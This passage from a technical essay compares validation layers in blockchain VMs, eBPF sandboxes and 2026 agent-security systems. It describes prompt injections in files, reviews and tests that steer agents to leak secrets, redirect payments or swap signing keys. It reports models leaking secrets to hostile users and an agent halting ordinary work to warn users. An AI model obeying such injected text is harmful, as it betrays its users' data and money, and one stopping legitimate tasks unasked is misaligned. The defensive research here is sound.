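Gao and colleagues measured how much the checks slowed a simulated financial futures exchange with 100 markets. They ran it on a 60-processor cloud machine with 2 to 32 threads. The type and ability checks together reduced throughput, the number of transactions completed per second, by 28% to 29%. The reference checks alone reduced it by 26% to 29%.

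The three groups of checks were not measured together. If their overheads simply add up, running all three would reduce throughput by about 45% at 16 threads. Aptos has reduced the overhead of the type and ability checks by exempting some code and deferring the checks. The reference checker does not support either method yet.

### Exempting trusted code

About two-thirds of the instructions in the benchmark belong to the Aptos framework, a library of standard contracts. The virtual machine skips the type and ability checks for this code, so the remaining checks reduce throughput by only 13% to 16%.

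The argument for the exemption is that nobody can insert hand-written bytecode into the framework. *Move VM Performance Improvements*, an Aptos design proposal, restricts the exemption to code whose deployment Aptos's governance process controls. Gao and colleagues add that developers always compile this code from source, so both the compiler and the verifier still check it. This would have protected against the list bug and the enum bug, which compiled code could not trigger.

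The exemption weakens the protection in other ways. The compiler and the verifier both analyse a program before it runs, so they may be more likely to contain the same mistake about the language's rules. Everyone who relies on the exemption also has to trust the people who approve deployments. Trusted code keeps no shadow stack, so the machine has to take the type of a returned value from the function's declaration, and the shadow stack would show that type even if the function returned a value of the wrong type.

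An attacker has exploited a comparable exemption on Flow, another blockchain. Flow's language, Cadence, also treats tokens as objects that programs can move but not copy, and checks types both before and during execution. Flow (2026) describes how an attacker defeated these checks in December 2025:

1. The attacker submitted a transaction whose input contained an "attachment", an add-on to a value. Flow did not fully validate attachments, so the attacker could bring in data whose actual type differed from its declared type. Later run-time checks would normally have rejected the data.
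2. Those checks skipped certain built-in types, because Flow's runtime creates most built-in values itself. But programs can create a few of them, including `PublicKey`. The attacker hid tokens inside a value declared as a `PublicKey`.
3. When the attacker deployed a new contract with this value as input, Flow copied the value, as its declared type allowed. The contract then used the copy as tokens.

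After 42 rounds of duplication, the attacker had about 88 billion counterfeit FLOW tokens. The realised loss was only about $3.9 million, because Flow's validators halted the network within six hours of the first malicious transaction and exchanges froze most of the counterfeit tokens they received. Flow has since extended the run-time checks to all built-in types.

Flow's exemption depended on an assumption about who could create a value, and the assumption was wrong for a few types. The Aptos exemption depends on who can deploy a contract, which is easier to establish, but it needs the same scrutiny whenever the deployment rules change.

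### Deferring the checks

Aptos's execution engine, Block-STM, runs the transactions in a block in parallel, starting many of them before determining whether they affect one another. If a transaction turns out to have used outdated data, the engine runs it again. When many transactions depend on one another, some threads are idle.

Aptos can use these idle threads for the type and ability checks. The machine first runs a transaction without the checks and records a compact trace. According to Aptos, the trace contains the number of instructions completed, the direction taken at each conditional branch, and the target of each call chosen at run time. Once the transaction's result is final within the block, an idle thread follows the same path through the bytecode, tracking types and performing the checks. This also saves work because the machine may execute a transaction several times but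 checks only the final execution.

If a check fails, the engine abandons the parallel run before saving the block's changes to the blockchain. It then executes the transactions one at a time with the checks switched on.

The table gives the results with 16 threads:

| Type and ability checks | Transactions per second | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,019 | |
| On all code, during execution | 1,427 | 29.3% |
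| On untrusted code, during execution | 1,691 | 16.2% |
| On all code, deferred | 1,690 | 16.3% |
| On untrusted code, deferred | 1,799 | 10.9% |

Deferral alone reduces overhead about as much as the exemption alone, so reaching the lowest overhead, 10% to 11% at 16 to 32 threads, requires both. With fewer than eight threads, deferral was slower than checking during execution because no threads were idle.

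Deferring a check is safe only while the system can still withhold the effects. Aptos keeps a block's changes inside its own software until the checks are complete, so the engine can discard them. The executor of the invoice task cannot recall a summary after posting it. It could read the invoices first and compare the reads with the grant later, if it finished every comparison before posting and did not release the files' contents until then. It must check the post itself beforehand, as it would a payment. The unchecked run must also be unable to damage the software that checks it afterwards.

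### Is the combination unique to Aptos?

Gao and colleagues say that no other virtual machine in production pairs a static verifier with complementary run-time safety checks. The Java virtual machine and Microsoft's equivalent for .NET verify bytecode when they load it and then trust it. Python and JavaScript check types at run time but have no static verifier. Ethereum's virtual machine does neither because its bytecode is untyped.

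Run-time type checks are not unique to Aptos. Flow describes defensive run-time checks in Cadence, its smart contract language, that guard against values of the wrong type in addition to static checks. These were in production before the December 2025 attack. Zellic's 2023 account of its work for Sui also describes run-time checks as an option of the Move virtual machine.

The narrower claim that the reference checker is new is more convincing. The closest existing methods, Stacked Borrows and Tree Borrows, define which uses of references are valid in low-level Rust code. According to Gao and colleagues, checking programs against them slows execution a hundredfold or more, so they are suitable for testing but not production.

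Sui has moved towards doing more of its checking before execution. Four Pillars, a blockchain research firm, describes a redesigned execution system that checks types and memory safety in advance and needs almost no type checks during execution. Its core grew from roughly 3,500 lines of code to 10,529. The redesign makes execution lighter, but much more code has to be correct before execution starts.

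### Two sandboxes for eBPF

Linux checks eBPF programs once, with the verifier described earlier, and then runs them inside the kernel. Two research systems add checks at run time. Lim and colleagues built SandBPF in 2023, and *SafeBPF* (Lim and Han, 2024) presents an improved version. Both systems modify a program's machine code after JIT compilation. The added checks therefore apply even if the verifier accepted a bad program or the compiler introduced an error.

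SandBPF changes every instruction that reads or writes memory. Suppose a program's sandbox occupies 2,048 bytes starting at address 0x5000, in the base-16 notation that programmers use for addresses. If the program tries to access address 0x9123, SandBPF keeps only the last 11 bits of the address, which give a position within the sandbox, and replaces the rest:

```
0x9123  ->  keep the last 11 bits  ->  0x123  ->  add the sandbox's base  ->  0x5123
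```

This technique, called address masking, makes every address fall inside the sandbox without checking whether the original access was valid. SandBPF also intercepts each function call and looks up the target in a list of kernel functions that this type of program may call.

A check slows a program only when the program executes it. SandBPF inserted 641 address masks into Katran, a program that distributes network traffic among servers, but Katran executed only 35 to 37 of them in a run.

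SafeBPF has separate sandboxed regions for a program's private data and for the data it shares with other programs. It can enforce these boundaries with masking or with memory tagging, a hardware feature of some ARM processors. The processor stores a tag for each 16-byte block of memory and another in each pointer, and raises an error if a program uses a pointer whose tag doesn't match the block's. This has a security advantage over masking, which silently redirects forbidden accesses.

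The results for SafeBPF in this table are for the version with memory tagging:

| | SandBPF | SafeBPF |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown on web servers | 0% to 10% | 0% to 4% |
| Slowdown on network tests | 4% to 31% | 0% to 7% |
| Known exploits blocked | 2 of 2 | 7 of 7 |

The two teams used different computers and mostly different eBPF programs, so the table doesn't show exactly how much SafeBPF improved on SandBPF. Lim and Han had no suitable processor with memory tagging, so they inserted ordinary instructions to imitate its overhead. They expect this to overstate the slowdown. When they attached 80 eBPF programs at once, the web server slowed down by 12%.

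One of the seven exploits that SafeBPF blocked used CVE-2022-23222, the null-pointer flaw described earlier, which a re-check of effects would not have stopped. The researchers also inserted forbidden memory accesses into compiled programs at random, and SafeBPF blocked all 10,000. This shows that the mechanism works as designed, but the test included only the kind of fault it was built to stop.

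### What the sandboxes still trust

Both systems remove the verifier and the JIT compiler from the trusted base for memory safety but add their own code to it. SafeBPF has fewer than 1,800 lines of code, about an eighth as many as the verifier had in 2024.

SafeBPF still relies on the verifier for other properties, such as the types of the values that a program passes to the kernel's helper functions. The sandbox enforces a looser rule than the verifier, since a faulty program can still corrupt its own data. A looser rule is often easier to enforce correctly, and this one still protects the rest of the kernel.

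Neither sandbox can make an unsafe helper function safe. Lim and Han point out that confining a program's memory accesses achieves nothing if the program can call a helper that gives it full control of the computer, so someone still has to decide carefully which helpers an untrusted program may call.

### What Linux has adopted

The kernel's developers have mainly limited who can use eBPF. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (Gbadamosi, Leonardi and colleagues, 2024) describes the system up to Linux 6.7, released in January 2024. By then, Linux disabled eBPF for unprivileged users by default and tightly restricted their use of it even where an administrator enabled it. Gbadamosi and colleagues conclude that eBPF is mostly useful only to users the system already trusts.

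Linux has some narrower run-time protections. When a program loads data through a pointer that the verifier has classed as untrusted, the JIT compiler arranges for a load from an invalid address to return zeros instead of crashing the kernel. On request, the compiler also disguises the constants in a program so that an attacker cannot use them to insert machine code.

Later kernel versions do more checking at run time. Version 6.9, released in 2024, introduced arenas, large memory regions where the compiled code itself keeps each access within bounds. This is close to SandBPF's approach, but it covers only one kind of memory. Version 6.15, released in 2025, added a lock that detects deadlocks as they happen and returns an error, which addresses a common kind of flaw in the eBPF runtime. Both are mostly open checks, because they handle conditions that the verifier does not try to settle in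 advance.

### From types and memory to granted effects

Move's type checks most closely resemble a re-check of effects when the type represents permission. In the list bug, the attacker wanted to perform an administrative action without authority, and the check rejected the forged key. A grant for an AI agent's task serves the same purpose as a `Capability`, but the grant is a list that the executor checks, whereas a `Capability` is an object that the program holds.

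However, most of a grant's conditions are not about types. `accounts.example.com` and `debug.example.com` are both host names, so a type check would normally treat them alike. A memory sandbox would not distinguish them either, since a program can send data to the wrong host without touching forbidden memory. SandBPF's check on function calls is closer to an effect re-check, but it checks only which function the program calls, so it would let a permitted posting function contact any host.

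The two kinds of check work well together because a memory sandbox can keep a faulty task from overwriting the grant and the counters, and the effect re-check can refuse requests that the sandbox would allow.

Comparing effects with grants should take up a much smaller share of the running time than the 28% to 29% that Aptos measured for Move's type checks. Those checks apply to nearly every instruction, while the invoice task causes at most 201 effects, each of which involves a file or a network connection.

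Avoiding false denials is harder with user-written grants. Move's rules are the same for every program, so Gao and colleagues could test their checker against billions of past transactions. Users write new grants for new tasks, and a new grant has no past runs to test it against. If the executor interprets a path or host name more strictly than the checker did, the user may not find out until the task stops halfway.

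## Experiments with AI agents and AI-written code

An experiment could directly measure the value of re-checking effects by running the same tasks and attacks on two versions of a system, both with a checker but only one with a re-check, and counting the forbidden effects in each. Several teams published related experiments with AI agents in 2026, but none made exactly that comparison. Some tested a check on the whole program before it runs, and others tested a check on each effect as it happens.

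### Checking the program before it runs

Odersky and colleagues built a system called TACIT to test their proposal that agents should write programs. The agent writes in Scala 3, a general-purpose language whose compiler can track capabilities. These are values that give code access to a resource such as a file or the network. Code that uses a capability it was not given does not compile, so it never runs.

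TACIT also uses this tracking to protect secrets. It wraps the contents of secret files in a type called `Classified`, and the agent's code can work on the contents only through functions that hold no capabilities:

```
secret = readClassified("secrets/key.txt")
secret.map(text => text.toUpperCase)       accepted
secret.map(text => httpPost(url, text))    refused, because it uses the network
```

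The result of the accepted line stays wrapped. If the agent prints it, the user sees the contents but the agent sees only asterisks. Schneider showed that no run-time monitor can exactly enforce information-flow rules like this one, so an executor that re-checks effects cannot reproduce TACIT's main guarantee.

TACIT has run-time checks, but their purpose is different from re-checking certified effects. When a program asks for the files under one folder, the compiler ensures that access ends when the block of code that asked for it ends. TACIT's library makes an open check during the run, refusing paths outside the folder.

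Odersky and colleagues tested the protection of secrets on a small software project with a folder of passwords, API keys and confidential documents. They combined 12 ordinary tasks with 10 prompt injections hidden in the project, which makes 120 trials. In another 11 trials the user asked for the secrets, either openly or while posing as somebody with authority. They ran every trial with and without the `Classified` wrapper and counted the trials in which a secret appeared in the agent's output:

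| Model | Attack | Leaks with the wrapper | Leaks without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Injection | 0 of 120 | 0 of 120 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Hostile user | 0 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Injection | 0 of 120 | 3 of 120 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Hostile user | 0 of 11 | 8 of 11 |

The wrapper mattered most when the user was hostile. The two models leaked little or nothing in response to injections even without the wrapper, so those 240 trials provide little evidence of how much the type system adds. The wrapper did not reduce useful work. Sonnet completed 99% of the ordinary tasks with the wrapper and 83% without it, partly because Sonnet sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection when the secrets were unprotected.

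*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to programs that request more code from a model while they run. A program might contain the line `agent[Int]("count the unpaid invoices")`. When execution reaches this line, the model writes a snippet of code, and the compiler checks it as if a programmer had typed it there. The snippet can use only the names and capabilities available at that point, and it must produce a whole number.

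The compiler accepts or rejects each snippet as a whole. Suppose that an account holds 100 and the program asks for code that subtracts 50 and returns the new balance as a number. The model writes:

```
balance = balance - 50
"remaining: " + balance       this is text, not a number
```

The compiler rejects the snippet because of its second line, so the first line never runs and the balance stays at 100. A system that found the mistake only at run time would already have changed the balance. But this protection covers only one snippet at a time. An accepted snippet can cause effects and then request more code, and if the model cannot write code that the compiler accepts, the task stops halfway.

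Both teams also used AgentDojo, a test suite for prompt injection, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. Of about 1,900 attacks on each system, one succeeded against TACIT and eight against LACUNA. Neither team reports how many would have succeeded against the same models with no defence, so the share that the compilers stopped is unknown.

### What the compilers have to get right

TACIT and LACUNA both check source code, so they depend on the compiler to reject bad programs and to translate the accepted ones correctly. Both teams list the compiler and the runtime as trusted.

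For the first job, machine-checked proofs show that the core of Scala's capability tracking is sound. But the feature is still experimental, and Odersky and colleagues say that it would take a further argument to show that "safe mode", the restricted form of Scala that agents must use, provides its intended guarantees. LACUNA adds code to the trusted base, because Zhao and colleagues extended the compiler so that a running program can call it again. They tested the result on roughly 400 combinations of program and snippet, some valid and some with typical mistakes, and the compiler handled all of them correctly. That is a modest test for a checker, and CertiBlock's checker had also passed its own tests before an audit found eight false acceptances.

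Neither team tested the second job, correct translation. TACIT's run-time checks would limit the effects of some translation bugs. If a bug changed a path or a host name, the library would compare the actual value with the folder or hosts that the program requested, and refuse a value outside them. It would not catch a bug that swapped one permitted host for another.

The compiler does not check programs that the agent launches from its Scala code, so Odersky and colleagues advise combining TACIT with a sandbox wherever security is critical.

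### What the compile-time check costs in ordinary work

Both teams measured ordinary performance on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. They compared agents that write checked code with agents that call the same tools one at a time. The two studies share a pair of domains, and both used a DeepSeek model:

| System | Model | Domain | Tool calls | Checked code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
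| TACIT | DeepSeek V3.2 | Retail | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| TACIT | DeepSeek V3.2 | Airline | 57.8% | 58.6% |
| LACUNA | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Retail | 80.9% | 58.8% |
| LACUNA | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Airline | 75.5% | 70.0% |

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT with three models, and checked code did slightly better for all three. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs to repair, checked code did slightly worse (41.7% against 43.3%).

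LACUNA lost much more. Across all four domains, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76% of the tasks with LACUNA and 90% with ordinary tool calls. This gap of 14 percentage points would matter to most users, though Zhao and colleagues describe the results as on par.

The check is probably not the main reason for the gap, since TACIT uses the same kind. Code for LACUNA seems harder to write. The compiler rejected 22.4% of the snippets that DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote for the retail tasks, while only 1.6% of DeepSeek V3.2's programs for TACIT's retail tasks needed a second attempt. With a weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, LACUNA's compiler rejected 89% of the snippets in the telecom domain, and most turns made no progress.

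When the compiler rejects a snippet, the model only has to try again. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions, the compiler rejected 8.6% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's snippets, and the agent needed an average of 0.7 retries per question. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the check did not reduce accuracy there, but they report no results without the check for comparison.

### Checking each effect as the agent works

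Three other designs were built for agents that choose one action at a time, so a checker has no complete program to examine. These designs fix a grant first and then compare every call with it.

PORTICO, the monitor that withdraws access after each subgoal, works from a grant written in advance. The grant lists the files and commands available from the start, others that the agent may request, and the events that end each temporary permission. The planning model also receives a list of its current permissions, which shrinks when one ends.

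Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with three simpler arrangements, using the model Qwen3-Coder 30B. In the table below, the figures for forbidden effects come from 17 scenarios that put tempting but irrelevant resources within the agent's reach. The figures for completed tasks come from 37 coding tasks, many of which need a file outside the agent's initial area. Santos-Grueiro ran each scenario and task five times.

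| Arrangement | Runs with a forbidden effect | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Everything available from the start | 100% | 97% |
| Fixed list of tools and paths | 82% | 97% |
| Sandbox | 86% | 97% |
| PORTICO with initial permissions only | 0% | 21% |
| PORTICO with temporary permissions | 0% | 87% |

Refusing everything outside a narrow initial grant was safe but nearly useless. Temporary permissions recovered most of the lost work. The same written grant both controlled the agent and defined which actions counted as forbidden, so the results showing zero forbidden actions are evidence that the monitor applied its rules consistently, but not that the rules were right.

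Ending permissions can also prevent agents from completing tasks. In a further test on real software projects, agents completed 31 of 42 combinations of task and model with PORTICO, and all 42 when permissions lasted until the end of the task. Some permissions ended too early, and some models did not request new ones.

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGrant*, have a language model write the grant. It does so from the user's request and a fixed list of tools, before the agent reads any outside content. Suppose that a user asks the agent to send a report to the owner of a project. The agent has to look up the owner, and the page it reads may contain hostile text. The grant therefore leaves the recipient open but states which query must supply it. In simplified form, TraceGrant then allows an effect only if four conditions hold:

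```
allow = operation and target fit the grant
    and the effect belongs to a step that is now due
    and every critical argument has an approved source
    and the effect's call limit is not used up
```

If only the third condition fails, TraceGrant reports which evidence is missing so that the agent can look for it. If any other condition fails, it refuses the effect. If a message contains suspicious material from outside, such as a script or a password, TraceGrant holds the effect until the user approves it.

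The team tested TraceGrant on AgentDojo and on Agent Security Bench, a second suite of attacks, with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the agent:

| | AgentDojo, no defence | AgentDojo, TraceGrant | Agent Security Bench, no defence | Agent Security Bench, TraceGrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 9.6% | 0% | 85% | 0% |
| Tasks completed without an attack | 85.3% | 80.7% | 84% | 80.5% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 73.1% | 77.3% | 42% | 83% |

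TraceGrant reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed by four or five percentage points. With the six other defences that Liao and colleagues ran on AgentDojo, agents completed only 56% to 75% of the ordinary tasks. The result on Agent Security Bench is weaker evidence about the checks on individual effects, because the attacks in that suite add a malicious tool to the agent's tools. TraceGrant records the list of legitimate tools before the attacker adds one, so it excludes the malicious tool from the start.

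A single grant for a whole task can still be too broad when several agents share the work. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, give the example of a coding agent that delegates running the tests to one sub-agent and editing the code to another. A sabotaged test prints official-looking instructions to replace a signing key in the source code with the attacker's key. A single policy for the whole task would permit the change, because editing source code is a normal part of the task.

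Their system, CapScope, sets an upper limit on the task's authority before any agent reads the contents of a file. A language model proposes the limit from the user's request and the names of the project's files, and ordinary code validates it. When an agent delegates work, the sub-agent receives only

```
{ c' in the requested permissions : c' ⪯ c for some c within the limit }
```

where `c' ⪯ c` means that `c'` permits the same kind of effect as `c` and covers no more targets. Permission to write anywhere under `src` can become permission to write one file there, but the reverse cannot happen. CapScope then compares every tool call with the permissions of the agent that made it. The sub-agent that runs the tests has no permission to write source code, so it cannot replace the key even if it believes the note.

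Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope on five Python repair tasks, with hostile text in one of five places, such as a source comment or the output of a test. They ran each combination three times, which gives 75 runs per arrangement. The injected action took place in 3 runs with CapScope and in 33 to 47 runs under the three alternatives, which either gave the agents all of the user's access or applied one policy to all of them. CapScope completed 68 of the 75 repairs, about as many as the alternatives, which completed 68 to 72. However, five tasks are a small sample, and repeating them does not make it more varied.

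CapScope checks commands but not what happens inside them, so an agent with permission to run the tests also runs whatever code the repository contains. Bouras and colleagues say this still calls for a sandbox.

### Attacks that stay inside the grant

Some attacks got past these systems because the grant allowed the harmful effect, and re-checking against the same grant cannot stop such attacks.

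TACIT's single failure on AgentDojo is a mild example. The user asked the agent to book one hotel, and an attacker had added praise for another hotel to the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user, which AgentDojo counted as a success for the attacker. Zhao and colleagues explain LACUNA's failures in a similar way, saying that a compiler cannot stop a misled model from misusing a capability the task needs.

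Liao and colleagues looked for such weaknesses deliberately. They chose 100 high-risk cases from AgentDojo and designed attacks with full knowledge of how TraceGrant works. The outcomes were:

- In 47 cases, the attack never led to an attempt at the dangerous effect.
- In 39 cases, the agent used the dangerous tool, but only on targets that the task allowed.
- In 12 cases, TraceGrant refused the call.
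- In 2 cases, the attack succeeded.

Counting every failed attack as a success for the run-time check would exaggerate its contribution, because it explicitly refused only 12 of the 98.

In one successful attack, the user asked the agent to pay a bill in which the attacker had changed the account number. TraceGrant correctly traced the number to the bill but could not detect that the bill had been altered.

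The other successful attack exploited a fault in the grant. The user asked the agent to adjust a rent payment according to a letter from the landlord, and the attacker had put a new account number in the letter. The grant required an approved source for the amount but not for the recipient, because the recipient is an optional argument of the tool that changes payments. The agent changed both. TraceGrant approved the call, and its check after the effect confirmed that the payment had been changed as authorised.

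This is a shared fault in the sense used earlier, since one omission in the grant undermined every later check. Human reviewers also missed it. Two people had written and verified reference grants for all 97 of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, and no generated grant was more permissive than its reference, so the reference for the rent task apparently had the same gap.

### Code that AI keeps rewriting

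Hu and colleagues make a further argument for checking effects in *Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects*, which considers system code, such as device drivers, that AI repeatedly rewrites. A check on the program has to be repeated after every rewrite, whereas a mediator that checks each effect remains valid because it does not depend on how the code works.

In the invoice task, suppose an agent rewrites `total_invoices` every week to handle a new invoice format. Each version needs a new certificate, but the grant stays the same, and the executor can compare each version's reads and posts with it as before. If a new version needs another effect, such as a post to a second host, the user has to change the grant under either approach.

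The value of checking at run time instead of repeating the first check depends on how much work the first check takes to repeat. Adapting a proof by hand could easily take an expert more effort than rewriting the code is worth. Repeating an automatic check takes little effort. TACIT's compiler checks a typical program in under a second, and LACUNA checks new code every time the model writes some. The argument therefore supports run-time checks mainly where the alternative is a difficult proof.

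Frequent rewriting also gives a checker more chances to make a mistake. If a checker wrongly accepts one bad version in 10,000, the error will probably never affect a program with one version, but it may affect a system that goes through thousands. The re-check then limits the damage from any bad version the checker accepted. This reasoning is plausible, but nobody has tested it on regenerated code. Hu and colleagues describe a design but have not built it.

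### Removing one layer at a time

To find out what the repeated check adds, researchers would need four versions of the same system:

| | No re-check | Re-check |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | A | B |
| Checker | C | D |

The difference in forbidden effects between C and D shows how much the re-check adds to the checker, and the difference between B and D shows how much the checker adds to the re-check. If the two layers catch the same cases, either difference can be close to zero even though each layer is useful by itself.

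TACIT's trials with and without the `Classified` wrapper resemble a comparison of B with D, because removing the wrapper removes a compiler-enforced protection but keeps the library's run-time checks. Those checks could not replace the wrapper, since the secrets were inside the folder the agent was allowed to read. Odersky and colleagues did not test the compiler's checks without the run-time checks. Zhao and colleagues removed neither layer of LACUNA, and CapScope's comparisons change how broad the permissions are, not how often the system checks them. ETAS's design includes both layers, but its prototype has no monitor to switch off.

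PORTICO comes closer, with one version that showed the planning model a broad menu of possible actions but kept the strict check at execution. In 20 runs, neither this version nor the full system, which has a narrower menu, let a forbidden effect through, and each completed 5 tasks. The broad-menu version blocked 84 attempts and the full system blocked 67. In a second small test, they blocked 39 and 48 respectively. The check at execution was therefore enough for safety in these runs, and the narrower menu had no consistent benefit. However, a menu does not check actions, and Santos-Grueiro's main experiments did not test the narrow menu without the check at execution.

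The precision of the check mattered more than the menu. A third version, with the broad menu and a less precise check at execution, completed all 20 runs but let through ten forbidden effects and stayed within the task's limits in only 15.

TraceGrant provides the most useful ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to find out what it contributes. Liao and colleagues kept the grant, which the agent could still read, but switched off the check on each call. They measured the result in two ways:

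| | With the check on each call | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls refused, out of 82 submitted directly | 100% | 11.4% |
| Attacks that succeeded, out of 949 in AgentDojo | 0% | 0.76% |

The 82 calls were altered versions of valid ones. Some used a value from the wrong source or went beyond the permitted scope, and others came too early or repeated an effect that the grant allowed only once. Without the check, the system refused none of the repeated effects. In the invoice task, this would let a second summary go out.

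The two rows differ so much because an attack has to pass several stages:

```
P(attack succeeds) = P(agent submits the forbidden call)
                   × P(system accepts it, given that the agent submits it)
                   × P(attacker's goal follows, given that the system accepts it)
```

The direct test measures only the second factor, which rose from 0% to 88.6%. In AgentDojo the first factor was evidently small, because the agent could read the grant and usually kept to it. Attacks succeeded in 9.6% of cases with no defence, so most of the improvement came from other parts of TraceGrant. A weaker model or a cleverer attacker could increase the first factor, which would make the check on each call much more important.

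In the direct test, agents completed 17 of 21 ordinary tasks with the check and 15 without it, so the check did not reduce legitimate work. Liao and colleagues attribute the difference to the guidance that comes with a refusal, although a difference of two tasks could easily be chance.

Even this ablation does not isolate a repeated check. Before the run, TraceGrant checks the grant for errors and gaps, but not the agent's actions, which the agent has not chosen yet. The check at execution is the first to compare a call with the grant. Without it, TraceGrant has a grant but no enforcement, which is closer to A than to C. The experiment is strong evidence that a grant needs enforcement, but it does not show how much enforcing it a second time adds to a working checker.

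### Compiler bugs and malformed tasks

Nearly all of these experiments test malicious inputs, so they provide very little evidence about the other two faults that a re-check is meant to catch. TACIT and LACUNA assume a correct compiler, so their attacks target the model, not the compiler. PORTICO, TraceGrant and CapScope do not compile tasks in advance, so there is no translation that could be faulty. LACUNA's tests show that the compiler rejects invalid snippets, but they do not test what would happen if one reached the executor.

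The closest test of accidental faults is another experiment with TraceGrant, in which Liao and colleagues made tools fail, changed the arguments between approval and execution, or made the result differ from what the task required. TraceGrant compares what the tool did with what TraceGrant authorised. It detected the fault in all 63 cases with this comparison and in none without it.

The result is relevant because a compiler bug might change an argument. But TraceGrant makes its comparison after the tool has run, while the re-check in `perform` happens before the effect. If a bug sent the invoice summary to the wrong host, TraceGrant would not report the task as complete, but the summary would already have been sent.

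To simulate compiler bugs and malformed tasks, researchers could insert errors into compiled tasks at random and attach certificates to the wrong tasks. They could then count the forbidden effects with and without the re-check. Lim and Han tested their memory sandbox in a similar way.

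## The costs of validating twice, and the case for doing it once

The number of forbidden effects that a re-check stops measures its benefit but not its drawbacks. A re-check may refuse valid effects and stop tasks halfway, and it gives engineers more code to maintain. Some engineers would rather put that effort into getting the first check right, and some think that testing a condition twice makes software worse.

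### Meyer's rule against testing twice

The best-known argument for testing each condition only once comes from Meyer (1992), the designer of the programming language Eiffel. In *Applying "Design by Contract"*, he criticised defensive programming, the practice of adding as many checks as possible to every module, even if its callers have already made them. Each added check is more code that can go wrong, which seems to call for still more checks. Meyer considered the resulting complexity the worst obstacle to reliable software.

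Under design by contract, each routine has a precondition, which the caller must guarantee, and a postcondition, which the routine guarantees in return. Meyer compares this to a courier who accepts parcels of up to five kilograms. The customer must keep to the limit, so the courier doesn't have to plan for heavier parcels. A programmer may put a condition in the precondition or in a test inside the routine, "but never in both". By this rule, if the checker guarantees that the invoice task posts only to the granted host, `perform` should not test the host again.

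Meyer's reasoning assumes a contract "between honest parties", in which a broken precondition always means the caller has a bug. Somebody who writes a task by hand and submits it directly to the executor has not agreed to any contract. According to the Eiffel tutorial, programmers should also use ordinary `if` statements, not contracts, to catch mistaken user input.

Meyer did not object to evaluating contracts at run time either. Eiffel's compiler could generate tests from the contracts, and by default it did so for preconditions. Meyer's reason for this default was that a released library has usually been tested thoroughly, while the programs that call it may be new and full of bugs. An executor that runs thousands of newly written tasks is in a similar position to the library. However, Meyer saw these tests mainly as a debugging aid, not as a defence against attackers.

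Khlebnikov and Lakos (2020), in *Defensive Checking Versus Input Validation*, offer a way to decide which tests can be removed. A defensive check tests something that must be true if the software has no bugs, so its owner can remove it once confident enough in the software. Input validation tests data from outside the trusted part of the system, and it must stay because bad data will keep arriving even if the software has no bugs.

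The executor's tests of the signature and the hash are input validation. If an uncertified task can reach `perform`, the comparison there is also input validation, and Meyer's argument fails. If the loading tests reliably exclude such tasks, the comparison is a defensive check, because a forbidden request from a certified task means that the system has a bug. Meyer's argument then has some force, but only as far as the owner has good reason to trust the compiler and the checker. Khlebnikov and Lakos expect trust to grow because software usually loses bugs as it ages. A checker like Move's is less likely to do so, because it has to handle new language features every year or so.

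### Validation scattered through a program

Security researchers object to repeated tests for a different reason. In *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, Momot, Bratus and colleagues use the term "shotgun parsing" for code that mixes validation with processing, in the hope that one test or another will catch each bad input. Such a program may detect a problem only after processing part of the input, which leaves its state hard to predict. The researchers examined 47 vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, and attributed 13 mainly to shotgun parsing. They advise validating the whole input at a clear boundary before doing anything with it.

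This is a good argument against relying on the re-check alone. It is weaker against a re-check that follows a complete first check and sends every effect through one function. The re-check becomes scattered if each tool has its own wrapper with its own rules for what the grant allows.

A design that validates only at the boundary also fails when the boundary is bypassed. A 2016 flaw in Rails, a framework for building websites, let attackers reach other folders because a developer forgot to filter dots out of file paths. The only remaining check was the operating system's, which had no information about which folders the website was supposed to expose. A second check at that point would have needed the application's own rules, which a grant provides.

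### When the two checks disagree

Suppose an administrator moves the invoices to a larger disk and leaves a symbolic link at `/work` so that old paths still work. The checker compares the text of the path with the grant and accepts the task. The executor asks the operating system where the opened file really is, which is normally the safer method:

```
grant covers         /work/invoices
task requests        /work/invoices/march.txt
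system reports       /disk2/work/invoices/march.txt      refused
```

This is a false denial, because the user granted access to that folder. The executor should have resolved the granted folder the same way before comparing the two.

Here the task fails at its first read, but a difference in how the checker and executor compare addresses could cause a failure much later. The compiler might add the standard port for secure connections and write the host as `accounts.example.com:443`. If only the checker treats this as equivalent to `accounts.example.com`, the executor refuses the post after the task has read all 200 invoices.

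Even a low rate of false denials matters in a long task. If the re-check wrongly refuses a fraction *p* of valid effects, independently of one another, a task with *n* effects stops by mistake with probability

```
P(wrongful stop) = 1 − (1 − p)^n
```

At 1 false denial per 10,000 effects, this gives:

| Effects in the task | Chance of a wrongful stop |
|---|---|
| 201, as in the invoice task | 2.0% |
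| 500 | 4.9% |
| 5,000 | 39% |

In practice, false denials are rarely independent, because an executor that misreads a path will misread it every time. The errors are concentrated in fewer tasks, so fewer than 5% of the 500-effect tasks stop, but those that do will fail again whenever the user retries them.

The benefit has to justify these interruptions. Suppose there are a million tasks with 500 effects each, and 1% of the tasks would cause a forbidden effect. If the checker misses 1 in 1,000 bad tasks and the re-check also misses 30% of those, as in the earlier invented example, ten bad tasks get past the checker and the re-check stops about seven of them. It also stops about 48,000 valid tasks, or roughly 7,000 for every bad one.

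At 1 false denial per 10 million effects, the re-check would stop only about 50 valid tasks, or seven for every bad one. A company might accept seven interruptions to prevent one fraudulent payment, but probably not 7,000. Aptos saw no false denials when it replayed billions of past transactions, so very low rates are achievable, at least where the rules are the same for every program.

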